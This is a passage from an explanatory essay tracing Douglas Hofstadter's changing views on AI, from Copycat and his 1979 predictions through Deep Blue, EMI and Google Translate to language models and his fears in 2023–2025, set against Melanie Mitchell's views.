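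Hofstadter trained influential researchers, but few of them went on building programs like Copycat. Indiana University lists books by his doctoral students, but only Mitchell's and French's are about the group's models of analogy. Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) argues against the kind of reductive explanation of consciousness that Hofstadter favours. Pei Wang designed his own system for reasoning with too little knowledge and time, and Hamid Ekbia wrote a critique of AI. French later wrote a widely read review of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they have learned when they learn something new.

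The citation record also suggests that the work had limited influence on mainstream AI. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 151 citations of the 1992 paper by May 2026, or between four and five a year. The true number is higher, because the registry misses many books and conference papers, but some of the citations come from opponents. The count is still too low for a paper that had redirected a field, though it is respectable for one about method.

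### Why neural networks came back and Copycat did not

Neural networks had many of the same disadvantages as Hofstadter's work. Rumelhart and McClelland were psychologists who wanted to understand the mind, and their early networks handled problems as small as Copycat's. Neural networks also spent years out of favour with much of the field. Yet by the 1990s banks were using them to read handwritten cheques, and in 2012 one of them won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Hofstadter’s digital thoughts* (2013), a Mind Hacks post about the *Atlantic* profile, raises the question of what Hofstadter made of this new work, which combined statistics with a design inspired by the brain.

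Neural networks improved because they could learn from more examples as data and computing power became cheaper. Copycat did not learn from examples, so more puzzles would not have improved it, and a faster computer would only have produced the same answers sooner. This is the best explanation of why AI researchers did not return to Hofstadter's programs when the field became more ambitious again. The field's turn towards products better explains the neglect in the 1980s, when neural networks could not do much either.

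His isolation probably mattered most among psychologists. Gentner and Forbus also modelled human thinking and relied for years on descriptions written by hand, but they ran experiments, answered their critics and kept extending the same program, SME. They gained a much larger following in cognitive science than Hofstadter did. But SME did not become part of mainstream AI either, so Hofstadter probably would not have won over people like Norvig and Ferrucci by going to more conferences.

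## Chess, computer music and the first doubts, 1979–2014

AI researchers who took other approaches than Hofstadter's began to write programs that did things he had expected to require a mind like a person's. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had listed ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI, which he described as personal opinions that might change.

| Question in 1979 | Hofstadter's speculation | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
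|---|---|---|
| Will a program write beautiful music? | Yes, but not soon, and only if it has emotions like ours | Programs did it much sooner, with no sign that they needed emotions |
| How will programmers put emotions into a machine? | They can't do it directly; emotions will arise from how the program is organized | Open |
| Will a thinking computer add fast? | Perhaps not | Largely right; language models often got sums wrong that a pocket calculator gets right |
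| Will chess programs beat everyone? | Only if they have general intelligence | Wrong by 1997 |
| Could changing a few stored values make a program smarter, or fonder of baseball? | No | Mixed; in 2024 Anthropic got its model Claude to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying one internal pattern |
| Could someone tune a program to act like a particular person? | No | Mostly wrong; language models imitate people on request |
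| Will a program have a "heart", or only trivial operations? | Only trivial operations, but too many for anyone to see to the bottom | Right so far |
| Will programs become superintelligent? | He did not know | They far surpass people at some tasks, but not at all of them |
| Will they be just like people? | No, they will differ from us more than we differ from one another | Right so far |
| Will building one explain intelligence and the self? | Sort of, depending on what "understand" means | Engineers built language models without such an explanation |

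Hofstadter's predictions were most accurate when he described what a mind made of many small processes would be like. He expected such a mind to be slow at sums, for instance, because it would think about numbers as concepts, whatever its circuits were doing. He was least accurate when he assumed that a program needed the rest of a human mind to do something well, as he did in the two predictions that mattered most to him, about chess and music.

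### Why the chess prediction seemed sound

Hofstadter imagined asking a champion program to play chess and being told that it was bored with the game and would rather talk about poetry. He thought that real intelligence depends on the ability to jump out of the system, as a player of the MU puzzle does, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to a single game.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that Hofstadter had been persuaded partly by a friend, Eliot Hearst. Hearst was a psychologist at Indiana University, and Lawrence and Capshew (2018), in *Obituary*, also remember him as a strong chess player of Bobby Fischer's generation. Hearst (1977) opened *Man and machine* by quoting Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and the psychologist Earl Hunt's 1975 description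 of the chess programs of the day as "trivial opponents for master players".

Hearst argued that experts recognize a position as a type that calls for a particular kind of strategy. Programs instead worked through huge numbers of possible moves. He thought programs would never match the best players unless they could recognize such patterns. This view fitted Hofstadter's theory of high-level perception very well.

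A move that Fischer made in a five-minute game in 1970 illustrates Hearst's point. He retreated a knight to the corner of the board, usually a poor place for it, because from there it could reach a square where he could threaten to sacrifice it for an important pawn. Once he thought of the goal, the route was easy to find. Albillo (1997), in *Chess Bibliography*, gave the position to several later programs, and one of them still ranked a different move first after more than five hours. But by then such programs were beating grandmasters almost routinely, so they evidently did not need to find moves like Fischer's.

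Hearst's conclusion did not follow from the evidence about people, which could show that experts rely on patterns but not that every strong player has to. Even the claim about experts later needed qualifying, partly because of Hearst's own work. In 2003 he and Christopher Chabris compared games by 23 grandmasters and found that they made more and bigger mistakes when they had less time. Recognizing a pattern takes very little time, so the extra time presumably helped them look further ahead.

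Garry Kasparov, then world champion, shared Hofstadter and Hearst's doubts about computer chess. Scientific American (1990) reports that when he was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". The grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to a computer ten months later.

### How Deep Blue beat Kasparov

A chess program chooses a move by assuming that its opponent will make the best reply. Suppose it is considering two moves, each with two possible replies, and scores the resulting positions from its own point of view:

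```
move    scores after each reply    worst case
A            +9      −5               −5
B            +1      +2               +1
```

Move A wins a queen if the opponent blunders, but loses a rook if the opponent replies well. The program therefore plays B. If it examined B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that scores −5.

This shortcut matters because the number of possibilities grows fast. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 1.8 billion ways to play the next three moves by each side. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can reach the same decision by scoring only about 86,000 final positions, and use the time saved to look further ahead.

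IBM's Deep Blue combined this method with special hardware. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few dozen before each move, according to an extract from Somers's profile in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013). Kasparov lost the first game of their February 1996 match but went on to win it. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5.

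In the first game, Deep Blue offered a pawn sacrifice that Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he might have offered the pawn himself, because his instincts told him that White could probably win the material back and get a better position. He later learned that Deep Blue had chosen the move by searching far enough ahead to establish that it would win the pawn back, so the move was not a real sacrifice.

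### Was Hofstadter moving the goalposts?

After the first match Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." In the same interview, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He later compared Deep Blue's success to computers overtaking people at calculating the digits of π, which had not diminished human dignity. *How Hard Is Chess*, a Time essay on the match, makes the same point with pocket calculators, which do arithmetic without a mind.

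This is a reasonable response to the failed prediction. Hofstadter had said that a program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion, but as the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out, it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" (Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). Hardly anyone would conclude that it had general intelligence, so Hofstadter's mistake must have been about chess. Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, but he believed that any computer thinks to some degree when it searches selectively for an answer.

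A critic could respond to every machine success by saying that the task never needed thought, but then no achievement could be evidence that a machine thinks. Hofstadter avoided the worst of this problem because he had a second test, music, which had been on his list since 1979. But he also changed his opinion of chess after the fact. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated it as a creative pursuit comparable to composing, and in 1996 he called it "cerebral and intellectual", without music's emotional depth.

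Hofstadter also drew too narrow a lesson from his mistake about chess. It should have made him less sure of his prediction about music, yet he told Mitchell of that prediction, "I would have staked my life on it." He had believed that chess required general intelligence because playing it well seemed to involve so much of the mind, and he had the same kind of reason for his prediction about music.

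Davis thought the first match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game and working out where the machine was weak. That argument became much weaker when Deep Blue won the rematch. Davis had foreseen this possibility and argued that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. He was probably right, but that is a claim about what such a reasoner can do outside chess.

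The prediction also fails for chess programs with better pattern recognition. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading chess program while searching roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because its neural network had learned to judge which moves were promising. This was much closer to Hearst's account of human experts, but AlphaZero, like Deep Blue, could not discuss poetry.

### How EMI composed

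Hofstadter had been even more emphatic about music. He wrote that a program would have to live in the world and know longing and grief before it could compose like Chopin or Bach. He called it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces the two composers could have written had they lived longer.

In 1981 the composer David Cope, a professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz, began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program that composes music in the style of a given composer. Hofstadter later nicknamed it Emmy. EMI cut up a set of pieces by one composer and joined the fragments in a new order. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in its part of the picture.

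A simplified example with a single melody shows how the first requirement works:

```
in one mazurka:       C D E  leads to  F
in another mazurka:   F E D  leads to  C
new melody:           C D E  F E D  ...
```

The fragment C D E can come before F E D because it originally led to an F. F E D originally led to a C, so the next fragment should start on C. In a real piece the accompanying voices have to fit as well. The second requirement is that a fragment keep roughly the same position it had in the original piece, so material from the end of a mazurka tends to appear near the end of the new one. EMI also looked for short patterns that recurred across a composer's works, which Cope called signatures, and tried to keep them intact.

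In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter found an EMI mazurka printed in one of Cope's books. He knew all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas well and expected to see through the imitation. He played it several times and was "truly shaken". It had a few glitches, but it seemed to express something, and he could not find any plagiarism in it. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he writes that he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a music student who loved Chopin had written it. After playing the piece, he phoned Cope to find out more about how the program worked.

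Hofstadter admitted that he would have paid little attention to EMI if he had only read a description of it, because its principles did not seem new or promising. He had dismissed Deep Blue and SME largely because of how they worked, but he could not dismiss EMI's music.

### The Eastman School test

Hofstadter lectured on EMI around North America and usually asked his audience to tell its pieces from pieces by human composers. About two thirds typically recognized the genuine Bach. If everyone who couldn't tell the difference guessed, and half of them guessed right, then only about a third of the audience could tell.

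Hofstadter's best-known trial took place at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, where a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka followed by one by EMI. One listener found grace and charm in the first but thought it lacked Chopin's inventiveness, and judged the second "clearly the genuine Chopin". By Hofstadter's account, nearly all the composition and theory faculty made the same mistake. Kala Pierson, a student, wrote to him that the audience gasped when he announced the answer, and then felt "delighted horror".

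If the faculty had been unable to hear a difference, about half of them should have guessed correctly. Nearly all of them were wrong, so they must have heard a difference and misinterpreted it. EMI's mazurka matched their idea of Chopin better than the real mazurka did. That could happen because EMI drew on patterns found across many mazurkas, whereas a little-known one may be atypical.

But it was one vote on one pair of pieces, and Hofstadter had chosen both. Cope ran similar guessing sessions, which he called The Game. Hutson (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, reports that most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians only slightly more often, but that nobody had done a formal study. The results make it hard to deny that EMI could fool experts with a short piece. They don't establish how often it did so, or whether it could do so with a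 work as long as a symphony.

### What EMI seemed to say about people

Hofstadter set out his worries at length in the essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—and Doing My Best Not to Flinch". He had long accepted that people are machines in some sense, but it disturbed him that music, which he had always taken as "direct soul-to-soul messages", might come from a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain. In his gloomier moods he saw three possible explanations: Chopin, music in general, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought.

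Hofstadter had said that chess was more mechanical than people had supposed. He could have said the same about composing, but he was unwilling to say so calmly. He had never believed that he could learn anything about a player's soul from a chess game, whereas he felt he had known Chopin through his music since childhood.

A less gloomy explanation was that EMI was simple only if one ignored its input, the music of a man who had lived, loved and been ill. The nostalgia listeners heard in the mazurka may have been Chopin's, rearranged. EMI showed that a program without feelings can reuse the expressive patterns of someone who had them, but not that such a program could have invented those patterns. Hofstadter's prediction that computers would find no new kinds of beauty for a long time therefore still stood, although he had been wrong to scorn the idea of a machine that wrote new Chopin.

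Hofstadter was surprised that hardly anyone in his audiences seemed threatened, and he kept organizing discussions of the subject. In May 1996 he and Cope took part in a symposium at Santa Cruz on whether computers can compose creatively. In announcing it, UCSC (1996) reminded readers of Hofstadter's old predictions about chess and music. The following year he arranged a series at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* notes that he had been a vocal critic of major AI projects but had since found several areas in which programs gave "amazingly human-like results".

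### Kurzweil and the Singularity

Hofstadter then turned to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, begin to improve themselves and soon far surpass people, an event Kurzweil called the Singularity. Kurzweil's main argument was that computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, for example, it increases about a millionfold in twenty years. Hofstadter organized symposia on the prediction at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and invited Kurzweil to take part.

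Mitchell was less worried, because Kurzweil's arguments concerned hardware, and she saw no sign that software or scientists' understanding of intelligence was improving as quickly. Her objection was reasonable, but chess programs had improved mostly because computers became faster, so Hofstadter already had one example of faster hardware making up for a lack of insight.

Hofstadter regarded the Singularity with disbelief, distaste and fear. In an interview in January 2007, he said that books like Kurzweil's mixed sound ideas with crazy ones in a way that made them hard to separate, and compared the result to good food mixed with dog excrement. He had left the Singularity out of *I Am a Strange Loop* partly because it "sort of disgusts me". Yet he thought there was some chance that parts of the Singularity scenario would come true. He admitted that he would not have predicted Deep Blue's victory,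 or that a car would drive itself across the Nevada desert, though the car still seemed to him closer to a thermostat than to a human mind.

A year later he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, "it certainly would spell the end of human life". In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". He could consistently dread something he thought unlikely, but this preference gave him a reason to hope that AI would fail, and readers could fairly wonder how much that hope affected his criticism of particular programs.

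### The Google meeting of May 2014

Mitchell opens her 2019 book with a meeting at Google in May 2014, which the computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas had arranged so that some of the company's AI researchers could talk with Hofstadter. About twenty attended, and several said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field. Hofstadter told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." (Mitchell took her quotations from an interview with him afterwards, and says that they accurately reflect the content and tone of his talk.)

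He told them that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and described EMI and the vote at Eastman. He turned to Google's work on translation, speech and self-driving cars, and to its embrace of Kurzweil, whom it had hired in 2012. He still strongly doubted the Singularity, but worried that Kurzweil might be wrong only about the dates, and that people would notice nothing until computers had overtaken them. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust".

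According to Mitchell, the researchers looked mystified and even embarrassed, because they found none of this frightening and had heard it all before. She explains that Hofstadter feared intelligence and creativity would prove so easy to produce that a "bag of tricks" would be enough, not that AI would become too clever or malicious. He told her that if a small chip could trivialize minds such as Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about."

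His two main examples gave only limited support to this fear. Deep Blue could only play chess, and EMI depended on the composers it imitated. The neural networks Google was developing were a better reason for concern, because researchers could apply the same basic method to images, speech and text. Several people at the meeting expected this method to help produce human-level AI within thirty years. Mitchell had thought even a century would be too short, but the optimism of people she respected made her re-examine her view.

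Hofstadter showed little of this alarm in his public writing for years afterwards, while he criticized Google's translation system and later GPT-3. Six months before the meeting, the *Atlantic* profile had quoted him as responding "so what?" to Deep Blue's skill at chess.

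## Hofstadter on machine translation and language models, 2017–2026

Hofstadter was more open about his fears in interviews than in his articles. In a 2017 Q&A with Quartz, he said he had once expected computers to approach human intelligence without ever passing it, like a curve approaching a straight line from below. After the victories of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, he began to wonder whether the curve would cross the line and keep rising. People would then be to computers "as cockroaches or fleas are to us".

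Hofstadter did not think the programs of 2017 were intelligent. Google Translate had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup." He also described a traffic jam on the way to a lecture in Chicago, where some drivers were turning back across the grass between the carriageways and a few had got stuck in the mud. He had to weigh the risk of joining them against the risk of arriving late, and consider how far he would exceed the speed limit once the traffic moved. He saw all of this as part of driving. The designers of a chess program know in advance that only the pieces and the rules matter, but nobody can list everything that might matter on a drive.

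### Google Translate and the two cars

In January 2018 he published a longer case against Google Translate, *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, in *The Atlantic*. Google had recently rebuilt the program around neural networks, and some journalists were suggesting that human translators might soon do little more than correct its mistakes. Hofstadter, who had spent a year translating Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, admits in the article that he tested the program partly out of terror that the journalists were right and partly to reassure himself that they were wrong.

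One test passage describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". This is awkward to translate into French because the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so "sa voiture" can mean either "his car" or "her car". Google Translate's French version lost the distinction. Hofstadter wrote a French version that kept it by adding "à elle" (hers) and "à lui" (his), then had the program translate his version back into English.

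```
Original                      his car and her car
Google Translate's French     sa voiture et sa voiture
Hofstadter's French           sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui
Google's English from that    his own car and his own car
```

The last line contains the more serious error, because Hofstadter's French explicitly identifies which owner is a woman. Google's program translated each sentence separately, so it could not use the opening remark that everything in the house comes in pairs. But both owners appear in the same sentence, which would have been enough for anyone who pictured a couple. Hofstadter concluded that the program related words only to other words, not to ideas.

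He found similar errors in German and Chinese. A German book about Vienna between the wars used "Ungeraden", literally "uneven ones", for people whom nationalist professors wanted to keep out of the universities. Google Translate rendered this as "odd", as in odd numbers. Hofstadter chose "undesirables", which he had not found in any dictionary but worked out from the situation. His Chinese example was less fair to the program. Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) objects that one of the sentences was in Literary Sinitic, the classical written language, not Mandarin.

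Hofstadter denied picking only passages that made the program look bad, and reported that nearly every paragraph he tried produced blunders. But he did not count the blunders, and he thought graphs of translation quality reeked of pseudoscience. His examples were good evidence that the 2018 program did not understand what it translated. They could not show how fast such programs were improving, which mattered more for judging whether human translators were in danger.

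A friend had asked Hofstadter whether the program would translate almost perfectly if its database were a million or a billion times larger. He thought not, because understanding requires ideas and more data would not supply them. He expected machines to translate admirably only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". He believed this was extremely far away, and fervently hoped so.

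Current language models translate the sentence about the cars correctly. They could have learned the answer from the essay, which has been online since 2018 with the correct French in it, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Besides using more data, their developers adopted a network design that takes in whole passages at once, and they trained it to predict all kinds of text instead of only matching sentences in two languages. A larger database alone might therefore not have been enough, as Hofstadter argued. His claim that good translation needs a machine with humanlike emotions and experiences now looks weaker. He can still maintain that it needs ideas if he accepts that language models have some.

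### Absurd questions for GPT-3

In 2022, Hofstadter listed the translation of "complex, highly idiomatic passages" among the achievements of neural networks, and admitted that he had neither expected nor wished to see such achievements in his lifetime. The list opens his article in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. The rest of the article is mainly about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

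Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. It answered that the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on 13 October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the number of President Obama's friends is not prime because Obama himself is not a prime number. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He inferred that it had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. He thought most people failed to notice this because they asked about things that the text covered.

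The usual reply was that GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the text before the question. The original model continued whatever text it was given, so after a series of questions with confident answers, the most likely continuation was another confident answer, even to a silly question. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, had begun his prompt with an instruction to answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 then gave that reply to absurd questions and still answered sensible ones.

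This result weakens Hofstadter's inference, because a system with no trace of the relevant concepts could not have sorted the questions on request. He could reply that people object to nonsense without being told to, but they don't always do so. In 1980 the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds whether milk is bigger than water, and nearly all the children gave an answer, though nobody concluded from this that they had no concept of milk.

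Special instructions soon became unnecessary. A reader who tried some of Hofstadter's questions on GPT-4 in 2023 found that it answered them correctly, and current models usually point out that Egypt is a country and has never crossed a bridge. Developers now train models to act as assistants, which includes correcting a user's false assumptions. Newer models have probably seen the article in training, so a fair repetition of the test would need new questions.

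Hofstadter had allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognize absurd questions. GPT-4 recognized such questions without ever having acted in the physical world. Hofstadter also thought that recognizing nonsense would not make a system conscious. For that, it would have to know its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs. He considered this at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to it because "the world is changing faster than I ever expected it to".

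### The interview of June 2023

He sounded very different a year later, in a video interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim published in June 2023. He said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". When he first thought about minds and computers, around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and he had thought that making such rigid machines behave fluidly would take hundreds of years. Now he expected computers to eclipse humanity soon. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him as saying that part of him thinks this will take five years, part of him thinks twenty, and part of him has no idea.

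Hofstadter did not think GPT-4 was already more intelligent than people, because it still made so many mistakes. But he felt that it had something that merited the word "I", unlike a pharmacy's telephone system that answers "Gotcha", behind which he sensed nobody. He thought it conceivable that such systems would destroy humanity. If they did not, he thought, people might come to understand them no better than cockroaches understand people. He told Kim that he hated this prospect and thought about it every day.

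Language models had also affected his view of people. He said the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2014 he had told Google's researchers he feared AI would one day show this, and by 2023 he suspected it had begun to.

### A network that runs in one direction

Hofstadter was "completely surprised" that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. He said that it made no sense to him, but that this just showed he was naive.

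A language model passes text through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which works on the results of the layer below. During a single pass, no information travels back down. Brains have many connections running in both directions, and Hofstadter's theory of the self depends on a high level that influences the levels beneath it. He had good reason to expect that a mind would need similar downward influence.

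The standard reply is that writing an answer takes many passes. After each pass the model adds a word (or part of a word) to the text and runs again on the longer text. A model that has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately must do the whole calculation in one pass. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can read these results back and only has to add them to get 408. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so over a 200-word answer it can carry out 19,200 layers of processing, one after another.

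Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which has made the models much better at mathematics and programming. A model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next ones, so much of its deepest thinking depends on feedback, which Hofstadter's description of a one-way network leaves out.

The feedback is narrow, however, and is more like a person rereading their notes than like signals circulating in a brain. GPT-3 chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its choice carries at most 16 bits of information, while every layer uses 12,288 numbers to represent each word. The model also stores its intermediate results for earlier words and reuses them later, which preserves far more information. But it never revises those results, and only the chosen word passes from the top layer back to the bottom one.

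The reply also leaves part of the puzzle unexplained, because GPT-4 could often answer a hard question in its first few words, when hardly any feedback had taken place. If Aaronson is right that such feedback is too ordinary to count as self-reference, the reply doesn't save Hofstadter's idea of the strange loop either.

### Essays and a newspaper column, July 2023

Hofstadter's next statements were more hostile to language models than fearful of them. Sami Al-Suwailem, a reader, wanted to post the story behind *Gödel, Escher, Bach* on his website. To save Hofstadter the trouble of telling it, he had GPT-4 write an essay in Hofstadter's voice called "Why did I write GEB?" Hofstadter responded in *The Atlantic* on 8 July 2023 with *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*.

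Hofstadter called GPT-4's text "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder, and then gave his own account of writing the book. After typing up his first manuscript, he had written two dialogues in imitation of Lewis Carroll and, on a whim, called the second "Fugue". Nobody could infer such accidents from the finished book. In an excerpt quoted in the blog post *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he described language models as "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. He feared that the idea of truth on which society depends would suffer if enough people treated them as reliable authorities.

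His other *Atlantic* essay that month, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It’s Too Late*, is about what people lose by letting machines translate for them. He recalled a three-minute talk in Chinese he had nervously given to a club of AI enthusiasts in Hangzhou in 2018, and the emails of condolence he had just written in Italian to a friend's family. Software would have saved him hours, but the club would not have seen him struggling with their language, and the family would not have received words he had made his own over decades. He compared using the software to reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter.

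His argument had changed since 2018. He still mentioned translation errors in passing, but his argument would hold even if the translations were perfect. It is strong when the effort is part of the message, as in a letter of condolence. It also applies well to two friends he had described in 2018, who spoke each other's languages well but exchanged emails through Google Translate. It is weaker for someone who would never have learned Chinese and can now talk to people in China.

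The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks had recently taken comfort from the 2018 essay, so the interview with Kim startled him and he phoned Hofstadter. His column *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (2023) quotes Hofstadter as saying that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could".

They also discussed gist extraction, which Hofstadter had called the key to all intelligence. In Brooks's example, a columnist hears that someone hasn't read his column and replies that he never wanted them to, which a listener recognizes at once as sour grapes. By Brooks's account, Hofstadter thought AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and he asked how anyone could deny that it was thinking. He also believed that consciousness comes in degrees, so that a bee has less than a dog and a dog less than a person, and he expected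 that people would have to accept that the machines had some.

Brooks replied that the systems were piggybacking on human thought, because they had absorbed what people wrote about their experiences without having any experiences of their own. One could similarly say that the feeling in EMI's mazurka was really Chopin's. But a system has to do more than rearrange old fragments to recognize sour grapes in a conversation that nobody has written about before.

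Hofstadter's statements that summer are hard to reconcile. According to Brooks, he thought people would soon have trouble calling the machines totally unconscious, yet in the same month he wrote that they had "no inner life of their own". One reader found the interview so unlike his articles that he briefly suspected a deepfake. Some of the conflict is only apparent, since a powerful system can still produce misleading text, and Brooks was partly paraphrasing a phone call. But Hofstadter seems to have been undecided about whether there was any understanding behind the words.

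### Fear and disbelief in 2025

Hofstadter was still frightened two years later. In an email interview dated 21 June 2025, published as *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he compared humanity to a driver who enters a thick bank of fog and accelerates for fun. He had strongly doubted the Singularity in 2014 but now considered it "very possible". Around 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether intelligent machines descended from human work would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and he told Horgan that he was thinking of changing it to 2033. He declined to give a time frame, so 2033 reflects his alarm more than a forecast.

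Within weeks, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published a letter in which Hofstadter again sounded sceptical. The letter appears in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, which Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates to 9 July 2025. Hofstadter was replying to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. He had received dozens of similar emails, all treating recursion as a kind of holy grail. One chatbot had come up with the equation "Alignment x Love = Awakening". Hofstadter found nothing in these texts that resembled genuine thinking, and thought they recycled science fiction about conscious robots.

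Hofstadter attributed the readers' reaction to the Eliza effect, the tendency to assume that fluent words reflect understanding. He wrote that being an "I" means having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death.

A machine could presumably outthink people without being an "I" in this sense, so the letter is compatible with his fears. It is harder to reconcile with what he told Brooks about consciousness. Hofstadter still held the idea, argued by Sandy in his coffeehouse dialogue of 1981, that conversation will reveal whether a machine thinks. He judged the chatbots by what they wrote, decided that "the glibness is the giveaway", and attached an imaginary exchange, based on a passage in *Le Ton beau de Marot*, to show what would persuade him. But enthusiasts had chosen the passages he judged and had probably steered the chatbots towards this kind of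 language, so a more ordinary conversation would have been a fairer test.

### How far he changed his mind

Hofstadter feared AI and believed that machines could in principle think, a belief he had repeated in 2017 and 2018. Both views long predated the newsletter headline that first caught Brooks's attention, which said Hofstadter had changed his mind about deep learning and the risks of AI.

Hofstadter's timescale changed from "extremely far away" in 2018 to perhaps five or twenty years in 2023, but he published much less evidence for this change than for his earlier scepticism. In 2018 and 2022 he had printed his test questions with the machines' answers, so anyone could check them and later see that they were out of date. In 2023 he mostly described his impressions, which were reasonable given how quickly the old errors had disappeared, but no more systematic than his earlier tests.

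He also became less sure that intelligence requires something as complex as a brain. Whether language models count against that belief depends on what "complex" means. Their design is fairly simple, since every layer repeats the same few operations and most of the training has one goal, predicting the next word. But the trained network is very complex. GPT-3 contains 175 billion connection strengths, and nobody can say what most of them do. A defender of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* could compare this with Aunt Hillary, the book's complex ant colony made up of simple ants.

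But Hofstadter had expected a thinking machine to share the brain's general kind of mental architecture as well as have a large number of parts. Nobody designed language models to have active symbols or a self. Training might have produced something of the sort, but the models' success still gave him good reason to doubt that engineers have to understand a mind before they can build a machine that does much of what a mind does. It gave him less reason to conclude that the human mind is simple.

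### Why Mitchell did not share his fears

Melanie Mitchell had heard these fears for decades. In a podcast interview in late 2022, she said that language models obviously disturbed Hofstadter and that he was not sure what to think, "like a lot of us". She found the models' behaviour amazing at least some of the time, but said that people have no intuitions about statistical models on that scale.

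By 2026 Melanie Mitchell had different worries about AI from Hofstadter's. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she says the speed of progress surprised her. She worries that people will trust AI too much and hand over too much of their thinking to it, as Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, had warned. She thinks well-known figures who call AI systems sentient or scheming are wrong, and regrets that politicians listen to them. She also doubts that language models yet have the capacity for analogy, or the inner models of the world, that would let them cope with novelty.

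Mitchell regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by different mechanisms from human thought. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her proposal to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, whose behaviour is also easy to misread. One of her warnings is the case of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist discovered that he was responding to small unconscious movements by the people watching him. A language model might likewise reach correct answers by a method that fails when circumstances change.

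Her doubt about novelty now needs qualifying, because AI has contributed to recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which she also discusses with Quanta. But the idea of an alien intelligence does answer Hofstadter's fear that if a fairly simple machine can do what a great composer or translator does, then what they do must be simple too. That does not follow if the machine works differently, and he made much the same point about Deep Blue in 1996. The idea does not answer his other fear, that machines will leave people behind, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov without thinking like him.

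## Tests of analogy-making in language models, 2023–2026

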